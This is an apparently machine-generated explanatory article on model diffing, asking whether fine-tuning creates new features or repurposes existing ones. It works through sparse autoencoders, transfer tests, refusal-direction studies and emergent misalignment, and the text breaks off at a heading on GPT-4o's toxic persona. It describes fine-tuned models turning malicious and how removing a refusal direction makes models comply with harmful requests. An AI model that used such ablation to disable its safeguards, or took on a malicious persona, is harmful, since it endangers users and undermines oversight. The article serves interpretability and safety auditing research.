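# Does fine-tuning create new features or repurpose existing ones? The evidence from model diffing

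## What it means for fine-tuning to create a feature

Model diffing is the study of how fine-tuning changes a neural network's representations and internal algorithms. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text and code, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it by training it further, on far less data, to hold a conversation, refuse dangerous requests or reason at length before it answers. The fine-tuned model behaves in ways the base model did not, so something inside it must have changed. The question is whether fine-tuning created new features, meaning properties that the base model did not represent internally, or put the base model's existing features to new uses.

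Whether fine-tuning creates features or repurposes existing ones affects which goals training can give a model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that fine-tuning mostly selects and refines a character that the model learned to simulate during pretraining. If they are right, a dangerous model would have recognisable motives such as ambition or resentment, and auditors could look for those motives with examples from the pretraining text. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a related point in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of AIs with alien aims. It argues that a model trained on human writing plausibly has something like the human concept of honesty before anyone trains its motivations. Both arguments weaken if fine-tuning can create features from nothing. A goal could then depend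 on a representation with no counterpart in human text, and auditors would have no examples to search with.

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case where the difference between new and repurposed features matters. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, it began to give stereotypically malicious answers to unrelated prompts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour et al., 2026) reports the same effect under several other kinds of training. Whether this malice comes from an old feature or a new one affects how to find and remove it.

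### Features as directions

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. Between layers, the network's state at each token is a list of numbers called the activation vector, which has between 3,584 and 4,096 entries in the models that *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) covers. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it back to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and most model diffing works on it. A later part of the network "reads" a direction when it takes the dot product of the activation vector with a vector of weights, and "writes" a direction when it adds a multiple of that direction to the stream.

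Most of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis: a model represents each feature as a direction in activation space. An activation is then a weighted sum, which *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses as its working definition:

$$a(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly that feature is present in input $x$. The hypothesis does not specify what counts as a feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the word broadly for any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside the model.

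A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model may represent many more features than that. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) starts from the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks fit in the extra features by letting their directions overlap. If two feature directions have a cosine of 0.5, an activation that carries one of them at strength 4 also has a component of strength 2 along the other. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues) proposes that emergent misalignment arises this way, when fine-tuning amplifies one feature and thereby strengthens nearby harmful features.

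Superposition is also the usual explanation for why individual neurons make poor units of analysis. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) found that randomly chosen neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet typically fired in several unrelated contexts, and that the directions a sparse autoencoder learned were significantly easier to interpret.

### Sparse autoencoders, latents and features

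A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a large sample of activations from a fixed model, in the hope of recovering the model's feature directions. Its encoder turns an activation $a$ into a list of non-negative numbers $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\,a+b_e),\qquad \hat a=W_d\,z+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise a loss with two terms:

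$$L=\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty, the sum of the entries of $z$ times a constant $\lambda$, which pushes most entries to zero on any given input. The SAE in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* has this form, with $\lambda$ at 0.001 and 256 entries in $z$, while one of the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had a million. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries. The unexplained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction misses.

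Each entry of $z$, together with its column of $W_d$, is a latent. The entry gives the strength at which the latent fires on an input, and the column gives its direction. Latents belong to the SAE and features to the model, a distinction *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) also draws, and minimising the loss doesn't guarantee that they match. Take a toy model whose activations have three entries. It represents "this is about medicine" along (1, 0, 0) and "this request is harmful" along (0, 1, 0), and a harmful medical request produces the activation (3, 4, 0). An SAE with one latent per feature rebuilds this activation exactly with strengths 3 and 4, for a sparsity penalty of 7λ. An SAE with a spare latent can give it the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and rebuild the same activation with a single strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. The merged latent gives a lower loss, although the toy model has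 no such feature. In real SAEs a common form of this is absorption, where a latent for something specific fires in place of a latent for something general on inputs where both apply.

### Four changes that all pass for "new"

The toy model also shows why the word "new" is ambiguous. Suppose a later layer computes a refusal score by applying the weights (0, 1, 0) to the activation, so the score equals the strength of the harm feature. A harmless medical question produces the activation (3, 0, 0) and a score of 0. A harmful non-medical request produces (0, 4, 0) and a score of 4. Developers then fine-tune the model until it refuses harmless medical questions with a score of 4. At least four different internal changes would produce this result.

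| Change | Activation on the harmless medical question | Readout weights | Refusal score, harmless medical | Refusal score, harmful medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| New direction | (3, 0, 4) | (0, 1, 1) | 4 | 8 |
| Old direction, new activation | (3, 4, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 4 | 8 |
| Old direction, new effect | (3, 0, 0) | (4/3, 1, 0) | 4 | 8 |
| New computation over old directions | (3, 0, 0), then (3, 4, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 |

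In the new-direction case, the fine-tuned model writes 4 units along the third axis whenever the topic is medical, and the readout has learned to use that axis, which the base model never used. An SAE with only the medicine and harm directions would miss 16 of the 25 units of squared length in (3, 0, 4).

In the new-activation case, the model gains no new features. The harm feature now fires on medical questions, where it used to be inactive, and on harmful medical requests its activation is 8 instead of 4. The base model's SAE still reconstructs every activation without error, and the change appears as an existing latent firing on new inputs. This is what Lindsey and colleagues mean when they describe fine-tuned models as recruiting old abstractions in novel contexts.

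In the new-effect case, fine-tuning changes only the readout and leaves the activations the same. Medicine itself now counts towards refusal, but comparing activations at this layer cannot detect the difference, whatever dictionary is used. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) isolates this case mathematically by keeping the pretrained encoder fixed and letting fine-tuning adjust only the linear readout on top of it.

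The last row needs a nonlinear step. Between the activation and the readout, the fine-tuned model has gained a unit that computes max(0, medicine − harm) and writes 4/3 of the result along the harm direction. On the harmless medical question, the unit outputs 3 and adds 4 units of harm. On the harmful medical request, it outputs 0 and adds nothing, so the score stays at 4. On harmless questions, the activation after the unit is exactly what the new-activation case produces. Distinguishing the two cases requires testing the harmful medical request or inspecting the layer before the unit.

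Researchers usually count a change as repurposing when it alters when an existing feature is active, how strongly, or with what effect, without adding a direction. By that standard the new unit is repurposing too, so feature reuse may not be reassuring. Marks and colleagues describe a possible version of this at the level of goals, which they call a router. If developers trained a model to maximise user engagement, it might develop a simple mechanism that tries the personas it already has and keeps whichever one holds the user's attention. No persona would need to have engagement as its goal, and every feature involved could date from pretraining, yet the system as a whole would pursue a goal that none of its parts had.

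To find out which change has occurred, researchers often intervene by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, $a' = a + \alpha d$, and observing the output. Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with SAE latents for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm, and the assistant's answers took on those traits. Steering is most useful for model diffing when applied to the base model. In the toy example, adding 4 units of harm to the base model's (3, 0, 0) yields a refusal, so the link from harm to refusal existed before fine-tuning. Adding 4 units along the third axis has no effect, because nothing in the base model depends on it. A successful steering experiment shows only that a direction can cause a behaviour, and fine-tuning may have produced the same behaviour through a different mechanism.

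### When two latents count as the same feature

Suppose that fine-tuning had turned the harm direction from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0.8, 0.6). The cosine between the two is 0.8, and the definition of a feature does not settle whether this is the old feature, slightly moved, or a new one beside it. Researchers need a test of sameness, and they have several. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three of them:

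- Decoder similarity is the cosine between the directions of the two latents.
- Activation similarity is the average product of the two latents' strengths across inputs, scaled so that latents that always fire in proportion score 1 and latents that never fire together score 0.
- Causal similarity compares what happens to the model's output when one subtracts each latent's contribution.

Researchers also compare the plain-language descriptions of latents, a test that Suvorikova and colleagues leave aside.

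Decoder similarity and activation similarity do not constrain each other, even when the latents reconstruct the activations perfectly. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two small constructions. In the first, the model has a single direction, active at varying strengths, and the dictionary covers it with two latents, one that fires when the strength is 2 or less and one that fires when it is above 2. Both latents have the same decoder direction, so decoder similarity is 1, but they never fire together, so activation similarity is 0. In the second, the model always writes two perpendicular directions at equal strength and the dictionary has one latent for each, so decoder similarity is 0 and activation similarity is 1.

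Causal similarity also depends on the rest of the model. Where the rest of the model acts linearly, causal similarity equals activation similarity times the cosine between the two directions after the later layers have transformed them. For example, the unit-length versions of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, which most researchers would accept as a match. But if the later layers use only the second coordinate, one direction raises the output by as much as the other lowers it.

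In the toy model's new-direction case, the harm feature fires at 0, 4 and 4 on the three prompts above, and the new direction fires at 4, 0 and 4. Their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 0.5. A unit of activation has the same effect on the readout in either direction, so their causal similarity is also 0.5, and it is below 1 only because their activations differ across the prompts. Someone counting directions would report a new feature, but someone comparing the effect of each unit of activation would report a second copy of the old one.

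Trained SAEs show the same disagreements. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes latents whose direction matches the target almost perfectly but which hardly ever fire, because other latents take the few active slots. Across the latents in that audit, the correlation between directional match and ablation specificity was only 0.657. Descriptions can mislead too. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same data from a tiny story-writing model, varying only the random seed. Two latents from different runs both fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". Weighted by mean squared activation, their overlap made up 98.75% of one latent but only 54.76% of the other. The two are clearly related, but labeling them "same" or "different" would lose most of the information.

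Two SAEs of the *same* model can contain different latents if they are trained from different seeds. So if an SAE of the fine-tuned model has a latent that an SAE of the base model lacks, the cause may be the SAEs and not the fine-tuning. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives conditions under which two runs should converge on the same directions as data grows. One condition is that a single set of directions, up to reordering, fits the data best, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Methods also differ in which features they count as the same. Lindsey and colleagues point out that an earlier technique, which fits one dictionary to every layer, matches features by direction, while their crosscoder, a dictionary that can fit two models at once, matches them by the inputs they fire on.

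### Three strengths of the reachability claim

The reachability claim is that fine-tuning can give a model only goals built from features learned in pretraining. People who seem to agree on this claim may mean quite different things by it.

The weak version of the claim is that developers' usual fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features, though it can sometimes create new ones. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Feature Drift*, where they suggest that tracking how existing features drift may explain more than searching for new ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, noted that many earlier studies had hypothesised the weak claim but that conclusive evidence was still missing. Marks and colleagues lean towards the claim, but they warn that features from pretraining may be easier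 to interpret than features from fine-tuning, in which case current methods would find reuse more often than it occurs.

The intermediate version is that fine-tuning favours targets near existing features. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives such a bias exactly for a very simple network in which each input dimension acts as a feature. Among all the solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, training picks the one with the lowest total penalty, and the penalty on a feature depends on how heavily pretraining used it. Suppose the initial weights have a scale of 0.01, the two layers start out balanced and the output weights restart from zero. The formula then gives a penalty of about 0.23 for assigning a coefficient of 1 to a feature that already had that coefficient in pretraining, and about 1.81 for assigning it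 to an unused feature. Although the penalty on the new feature is nearly eight times as large, training will still use it if no solution with a lower total penalty fits the data. The bias also depends on the initial weights, and at one extreme of the balance between layers, the formula no longer contains the pretraining task.

The strong version of the repurposing claim is that fine-tuning can only use features the base model already has. This is false for neural networks in general. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, consider a network that has learned all but one of the features a task requires and has one spare unit with a tiny random weight. They prove that fine-tuning turns the spare unit towards the missing feature and leaves the others intact, using a number of examples proportional to the input dimension.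 A network trained from scratch needs more examples than that. The proof assumes favourable conditions, with Gaussian inputs, perpendicular features and only one feature missing. A defender of the strong version could limit it to large language models under realistic training. They could also count any combination of old directions as old, but a large dictionary spans every direction, so the claim would then rule out nothing. Marks and colleagues do not defend the strong version. They think post-training (their term for fine-tuning a base model into an assistant) probably can teach behaviours from scratch, and they expect more of this as developers scale it up.

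## Dictionaries from the base model applied to the fine-tuned model

The simplest test for new features uses one dictionary. Researchers train an SAE on the base model, freeze it, and apply it to the fine-tuned model's activations. If fine-tuning only changed when and how strongly existing features fire, the SAE should reconstruct the new activations about as well as it reconstructed the base model's. If fine-tuning added directions, the SAE has no latents for them, so its reconstruction error should grow.

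The usual measure of that error is the unexplained variance:

$$U=\frac{\sum_x\lVert a(x)-\hat a(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x\lVert a(x)-\bar a\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the mean activation, so an SAE that always output the mean would score 1. Researchers also measure spliced loss, which is how much worse the model predicts the next token when they replace the activation with its reconstruction. Unexplained variance weights a direction by its size, whereas spliced loss weights it by how much the later layers depend on it to predict text.

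Researchers first ran this test in 2024, on a middle layer of three small base models and their chat versions. It worked well on Mistral-7B, where splicing in the base model's SAE gave nearly the same loss as splicing in an SAE trained on the chat model. For comparison, the chat model's loss on web text was 1.70 normally and 10.37 with the activation set to zero. Results were similar on Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but the base SAE failed on the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had moved unusually far from the base model's. The SAEs also failed on the fewer than 1% of activations with very large norms, many of them at the token that marks the start of a text, and the researchers left these out of most averages. On Mistral, they fixed this failure by training the base SAE on 5 million more tokens, compared with the 800 million used to train an SAE from scratch.

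A follow-up post, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, extended the test to Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics and Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code. The Python model started from the chat version of Gemma, so it was two rounds of training away from the base model.

| | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma v1 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between base and fine-tuned activations | 0.965 | 0.669 |
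| Unexplained variance, base model | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Unexplained variance, fine-tuned model | 0.42 | 11.27 |
| Loss added by splicing, base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Loss added by splicing, fine-tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |
| Latents that never fired, base model | 0.76% | 48.1% |
| Latents that never fired, fine-tuned model | 0.64% | 0.1% |

On the mathematics model, unexplained variance rose by ten points while the spliced loss barely changed. Most of what the SAE newly missed therefore made little difference to predicting the test text, which came from the SAE's own training data and not from mathematics. On the Python model, the SAE's error was eleven times the variance, far worse than always outputting the mean. Nearly half of that SAE's 16,384 latents had been silent on the base model across 256,000 tokens, and almost all of these silent latents fired on the Python model. An SAE that cannot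 reconstruct the activations does not reliably show which features are present, so this change is not good evidence that thousands of old features were firing on new inputs. A change in which latents fire is evidence of repurposing only where the SAE still reconstructs the activations well.

Base SAEs did transfer to the next generation of Gemma. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and trained a few on the chat version of the 9B model for comparison. They generated 1,024 responses with the chat model and reconstructed its activations with both the base and chat SAEs. The base SAEs did almost as well on spliced loss but left more variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning re-weights old features and adds some chat-specific ones, which have little effect on the next token.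 Researchers still rely on the transfer result. For example, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies the base SAEs directly to the chat model at all 42 layers.

### Separating new text from a new model

An SAE can do worse on a chat model because the model has changed, or because conversations differ from the web text the SAE was trained on. Galichin and colleagues measured the two effects separately. They used six base models and their chat versions (Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3 at 3 and 8 billion, and Qwen2.5 at 3 and 7 billion). In each base model they chose three layers, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of its depth, and trained an SAE for each layer on 2 billion tokens of web text. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with 100 active at a time. They measured unexplained variance for the base model on web text, the base model on conversations, and the chat model on conversations.

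Moving from web text to conversations raised unexplained variance by about 5%. Moving from the base model to the chat model, on the same conversations, added another 2 to 3%. So roughly two thirds of the increase came from the change in text rather than from fine-tuning. The Qwen2.5 SAEs lost very little in any setting, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

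A smaller experiment on a single model agrees with the first figure. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), who had run the first transfer tests, trained an SAE on the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B using web text. It explained 80.8% of the variance on web text and 75.4% on conversations, a drop of 5.4 points within the same model.

Galichin and colleagues also trained SAEs on the chat models as an upper bound, and the base SAEs fell about 9% short of it. Those chat SAEs were trained on conversations, so this gap again combines the effect of the text with the effect of the model. The 2 to 3% figure is the cleanest estimate of how much fine-tuning itself reduced the dictionary's performance.

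Galichin and colleagues explain this small loss with their "feature drift" hypothesis, that fine-tuning repurposes existing features. Other researchers have argued that fine-tuning also repurposes the persona features behind emergent misalignment and a direction behind backtracking in reasoning models. Whether a small loss supports the hypothesis depends on how a new direction would affect a frozen dictionary.

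### What a frozen dictionary does with a new direction

A frozen SAE has a fixed list of latents, so a direction that fine-tuning adds cannot appear as its own latent. The toy dictionary from the previous section has one latent for medicine at (1, 0, 0) and one for harm at (0, 1, 0). If fine-tuning teaches the model to write a new direction, (0, 0.6, 0.8), at strength 5 on medical questions, the activation (3, 0, 0) becomes (3, 3, 4). The SAE gives medicine and harm a strength of 3 each and misses the 4 along the third axis. The added vector has a squared length of 25, of which 16 is error. The harm latent captures the other 9 and so fires on a medical question, which an analyst would record as repurposing.

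If the new direction had been (0.6, 0.8, 0), the SAE would have rebuilt it with no error. Real dictionaries are closer to this case than the toy example is. With 65,536 latents in a space of a few thousand dimensions, any new direction overlaps with many existing latents, and the SAE will rebuild part of it from them.

An increase in error does not establish novelty either. If fine-tuning turned the harm direction to (0, 0.8, 0.6), which may still count as the same feature, the SAE would miss 36% of its squared length. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, work out this cost for a simplified dictionary, which keeps the $k$ directions along which activations vary most and discards the rest. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the new model's activations, $P_0$ the projection onto the old model's $k$ best directions, and $P$ the projection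 onto the new model's. The extra error from keeping the old dictionary is

$$S=\mathrm{tr}\big[(P-P_0)\,\Sigma\big]\ge 0$$

With two dimensions and $k=1$, this equals the gap between the two variances times $\sin^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the old and new best directions. Suppose the variances are 100 and 10, and fine-tuning rotates the strong direction by 20 degrees. The best possible dictionary then leaves 10 of the 110 units of variance unexplained (9%), while the old one leaves 20.5 (19%), even though the model still has one strong direction and one weak one.

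Gupte and colleagues observed the same kind of decay in real models. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations, each on text generated by the previous one, and compared them with copies trained on real text for just as long. The original SAEs fitted the self-trained models progressively worse. Training the SAEs a little further on each generation removed most of the gap, which suggests that much of it came from an outdated dictionary.

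The updated SAEs reconstructed activations well, but their individual latents had become less useful. On Pythia, Gupte and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these latents. Classifiers that used every latent recovered their performance, but those limited to the few most useful latents still did worse than on the real-text copies. The information was still present but had spread over more latents.

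Average reconstruction error can also hide an important new direction if it fires rarely. Suppose activations lie at an average squared distance of 100 from their mean and the base SAE fails to reconstruct 20 of that, so unexplained variance is 20%. Fine-tuning adds a direction perpendicular to everything the SAE can reconstruct, and the model writes it at strength 8 on the token just before it answers a harmful request. If a conversation lasts 100 tokens and one conversation in ten contains a harmful request, the direction fires on one token in 1,000. On those tokens, it adds 8² = 64 to both the error and the total, so the SAE fails to reconstruct 84 out of 164, or 51%. Across all tokens, unexplained variance rises only from 20% to 20.05%.

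The 2 to 3% that Galichin and colleagues measured is around fifty times larger than this, if it is in percentage points. That leaves room for dozens of new directions of this kind, but there could equally be none, since old directions that turned slightly would produce the same figure. Spliced loss does not settle the question either. If removing the new direction raised the loss by 2 each time it fired, the average would rise by only 0.002, while the Mistral SAE in the follow-up post already adds 0.15 on its own base model. The new chat features that Lieberum and colleagues speculate about would be hard to detect this way for the same reason.

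Measuring the change alone avoids the averaging, but an SAE may reconstruct the change poorly. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) found that the Gemma Scope SAEs reconstruct the difference between base and fine-tuned activations with an error larger than the difference itself, though they were trained only on whole activations.

### Tokens on which the two models diverge

Galichin and colleagues did look beyond the average. They ran 10 million tokens of the same web text through each base model and its chat version, and kept only the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. For the median model these made up 13.0% of tokens at the early layer, 17.1% at the middle layer and 12.7% at the late one. On these tokens they computed two quantities. The explained ratio compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two activations:

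$$\mathrm{ER}=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}},\,\mathrm{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\big)}{\mathrm{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}},\,x_{\text{base}}\big)}$$

MSE is the mean squared error. In the toy model, ER is 0 in the new-activation case, because the SAE reconstructs the fine-tuned activation exactly, and 1 in the new-direction case, because the SAE misses the whole change. ER ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the six models, and Galichin and colleagues conclude that the base SAEs capture patterns specific to the chat models.

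The ratio is harder to interpret for a real SAE, because the numerator includes the error the SAE would make on any activation. For example, two activations of squared length 100 with a cosine of 0.85 have a squared distance of 30. An SAE that has a squared error of 20 on every activation but captures the whole change has an ER of 0.67. An SAE that usually has a squared error of 5, but also misses 10 units along a new direction, has an ER of 0.5. The second ratio is lower and apparently better, even though that SAE misses a new direction. Values between 0.3 and 0.7 rule out the possibility that the dictionary misses the entire change, but a sizeable part of the change could still lie outside it.

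The intersection ratio compares the set of latents that fire on the base activation, $f_{\text{base}}$, with the set that fires on the chat activation:

$$\mathrm{IR}=\frac{|f_{\text{base}}\cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}}\cup f_{\text{chat}}|}$$

The intersection ratio ran from 0.1 to 0.5. Exactly 100 latents fire on each activation, so the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them on the same token. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that a low ratio could also mean that the SAE represents the chat model badly, and they rule this out by pointing to the small loss in unexplained variance. But that loss is an average over all tokens, while the intersection ratio covers only the 13 to 17% of tokens on which the models disagree most. Since the activations differ on those tokens, the active latents should differ too. The figures show that fine-tuning redistributes activity among existing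 latents on a large scale, but not that this is all it does.

### The refusal case study

Galichin and colleagues then studied refusal, which chat training strengthens. Earlier researchers had found that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. Removing it makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes a model refuse harmless ones. If feature drift explains refusal, a combination of old latents should approximate this direction, and those latents should respond to harmful requests in the chat model but not in the base model.

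The test used layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. Galichin and colleagues computed the refusal direction as the chat model's mean activation on harmful requests minus its mean activation on harmless ones, taken at the last token before the reply. They ranked the base SAE's latents twice, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's, by how much more strongly each latent fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones. From each ranking they took the top $k$ latents and found the non-negative combination of their directions closest to the refusal direction.

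| Latents used | Cosine, chat ranking | Squared length unexplained, chat ranking | Cosine, base ranking | Squared length unexplained, base ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.991 | 0.01 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.912 | 0.12 | 0.987 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.811 | 0.31 | 0.902 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.738 | 0.34 | 0.882 |

The two kinds of column carry the same information, because the best fit leaves a share of $1-\cos^2$ unexplained. A cosine of 0.51 means that 64 old latents account for 26% of the refusal direction's squared length and leave 74% unexplained. The match is still well above chance, since 64 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would account for less than 3% of a random vector's squared length. Only 5 of the 64 latents appeared in both rankings.

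To test whether the approximate direction $r_k$ had any causal effect, Galichin and colleagues removed it from the chat model's activations at every layer:

$$x\leftarrow x-r_k\,(r_k^{\top}x)$$

Before the intervention, a classifier judged all of the model's responses to 100 harmful prompts safe. Removing the direction from 64 chat-ranked latents reduced this to about 10%, as low as removing the true refusal direction did. Removing the base-ranked direction left about 70% safe. Adding the chat-ranked direction to the activations on harmless prompts made the model refuse about half of them, compared with fewer than 5% for the base-ranked direction.

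This is good evidence that refusal in the chat model depends partly on directions that the base SAE already had, but weaker evidence that it depends on nothing else. Removing a direction with a cosine of 0.51 to the refusal direction leaves 74% of what a layer writes along the refusal direction, yet refusals almost disappeared. Perhaps the later layers depend mainly on the quarter that the old latents cover, which would strongly favour drift. Or perhaps the model refuses only when the signal passes a threshold, and losing any quarter of it is enough to stop refusals. Removing the other three quarters would help distinguish these explanations.

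The contrast between the chat ranking and the base ranking is also less informative than it looks. The target is the chat model's refusal direction, so latents chosen from the chat model's activations were likely to fit it better even if the base model had its own refusal direction. The prompts also differed, because the chat model received each request in its chat template, while the base model received it as plain text followed by a line break. Some of the 59 latents that the rankings do not share may therefore be due to the format rather than the fine-tuning.

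The missing 74% could be a direction that fine-tuning created, or an old direction for which the SAE has no latent. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* gives evidence for the second explanation in a different model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained four SAEs on Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one for each combination of model (base or chat) and training text (web text or conversations). They compared how well each SAE rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction. The SAE trained on the base model with conversations beat the one trained on the chat model with web text. An SAE can learn the direction from the base model only if that model's activations already vary along something close to it, so in this model a large error from a web-text SAE reflected the choice of text more than the fine-tuning. Their explanation is that harmful instructions are rare in web text, so an SAE with about 32,000 latents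 gains little by using one on them. Galichin and colleagues also trained their base SAEs on web text.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, also tested the base models directly. On average, three base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model raised its refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, and removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals. In those two models, fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

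In LLaMA 1 7B, by contrast, removing the refusal direction stopped refusals in the chat version but not in the base model, which suggests that fine-tuning added to or replaced the original mechanism. The web text in LLaMA 1's pretraining data predates ChatGPT, whereas the pretraining data for Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 may have included chatbot transcripts. If so, some of the features already present in recent base models come from the chat training of other models. LLaMA 1 is also less capable, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of capability from that of pretraining data.

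### Similar activations, different latents

The first papers to run transfer tests concluded that base and chat models have very similar activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that activations can stay similar while the latents that a frozen SAE computes from them change a great deal. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving arithmetic word problems, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. Each task had 2,000 training examples except tool calling, which had 50. The starting point was the chat version of the model, so these experiments do not directly test what pretraining supplied.

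Every 400 examples, Chopra compared the current model with the original on 100 held-out texts. Raw activations never fell below a cosine of 0.96. The SAE's latent strengths, compared in the same way with a dictionary of 262,144 latents, diverged much further, and most of all at the late layer:

| After 2,000 examples | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference, raw activations | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
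| Sentence inference, latent strengths | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Refusal, raw activations | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| Refusal, latent strengths | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |

The cosine of 0.96 leaves enough room for a new direction, because two activations of equal length at that cosine differ by a vector 28% as long as either of them. The cosine also includes any component that the activations share on every token. If a constant offset made up 80% of the squared length, the part that varies from token to token would have a cosine of only 0.8. High similarity between raw activations therefore does not establish that fine-tuning left the features unchanged.

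The cosine of 0.557 has the opposite weakness, because the SAE's encoder magnifies small changes. In these SAEs a latent stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold, and then takes the full value. Suppose two latents with a threshold of 5 both receive an input of 5.1, and fine-tuning lowers the second input to 4.9. The strengths change from (5.1, 5.1) to (5.1, 0), and their cosine is 0.71, although only one input changed, by 4%. A random perturbation as large as the fine-tuning update would also lower the cosine between latent strengths, and without that baseline it is unclear how much of the drop reflects what the model learned. The cosine also cannot reveal a new direction, since both sets of strengths belong to the old latents.

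Chopra also reports that refusal training disrupts shallow layers more than the other tasks do, with 30 disrupted latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. However, the analysis selects the ten most affected latents for each unusual direction of change, so these counts reflect three unusual directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, not the number of latents that refusal training affected.

Two experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, connect shifts in latents more closely to what a model can do. They fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B on 817 mathematics problems and applied an SAE from before the fine-tuning. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most-changed latents to zero quickly reduced the model's accuracy on mathematics, while zeroing random latents did little. On its own this result is ambiguous.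 Latents that matter for mathematics could have changed most because they were the most active on mathematics problems, and removing them might have hurt the original model just as much.

In the other experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the original model worked solutions in its prompt and recorded which latents changed. Of the 100 latents that changed most under fine-tuning, 57% were also among the 100 that changed most under the prompt. A prompt does not alter a model's weights, so it cannot create a feature. For those latents, at least, the original model could already produce the same general kind of shift when given suitable text.

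## Existing directions behind new behaviours

Some researchers start from one behaviour that appeared during fine-tuning and test whether the base model already had the direction that drives it, rather than comparing all of the two models' activations with a frozen dictionary. The idea that fine-tuning repurposes existing mechanisms comes from early work on circuits, which are groups of connected components that perform a task. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) summarises two of these studies. Prakash and colleagues (2024) copied the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, from a fine-tuned model into its base model. They found that fine-tuning had improved an entity-tracking circuit already present in the base model. Jain and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning learned a minimal "wrapper" around existing capabilities.

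Both results concern capabilities. Emergent misalignment is a harder case for the repurposing hypothesis, because the new behaviour seems to have little to do with the training data.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

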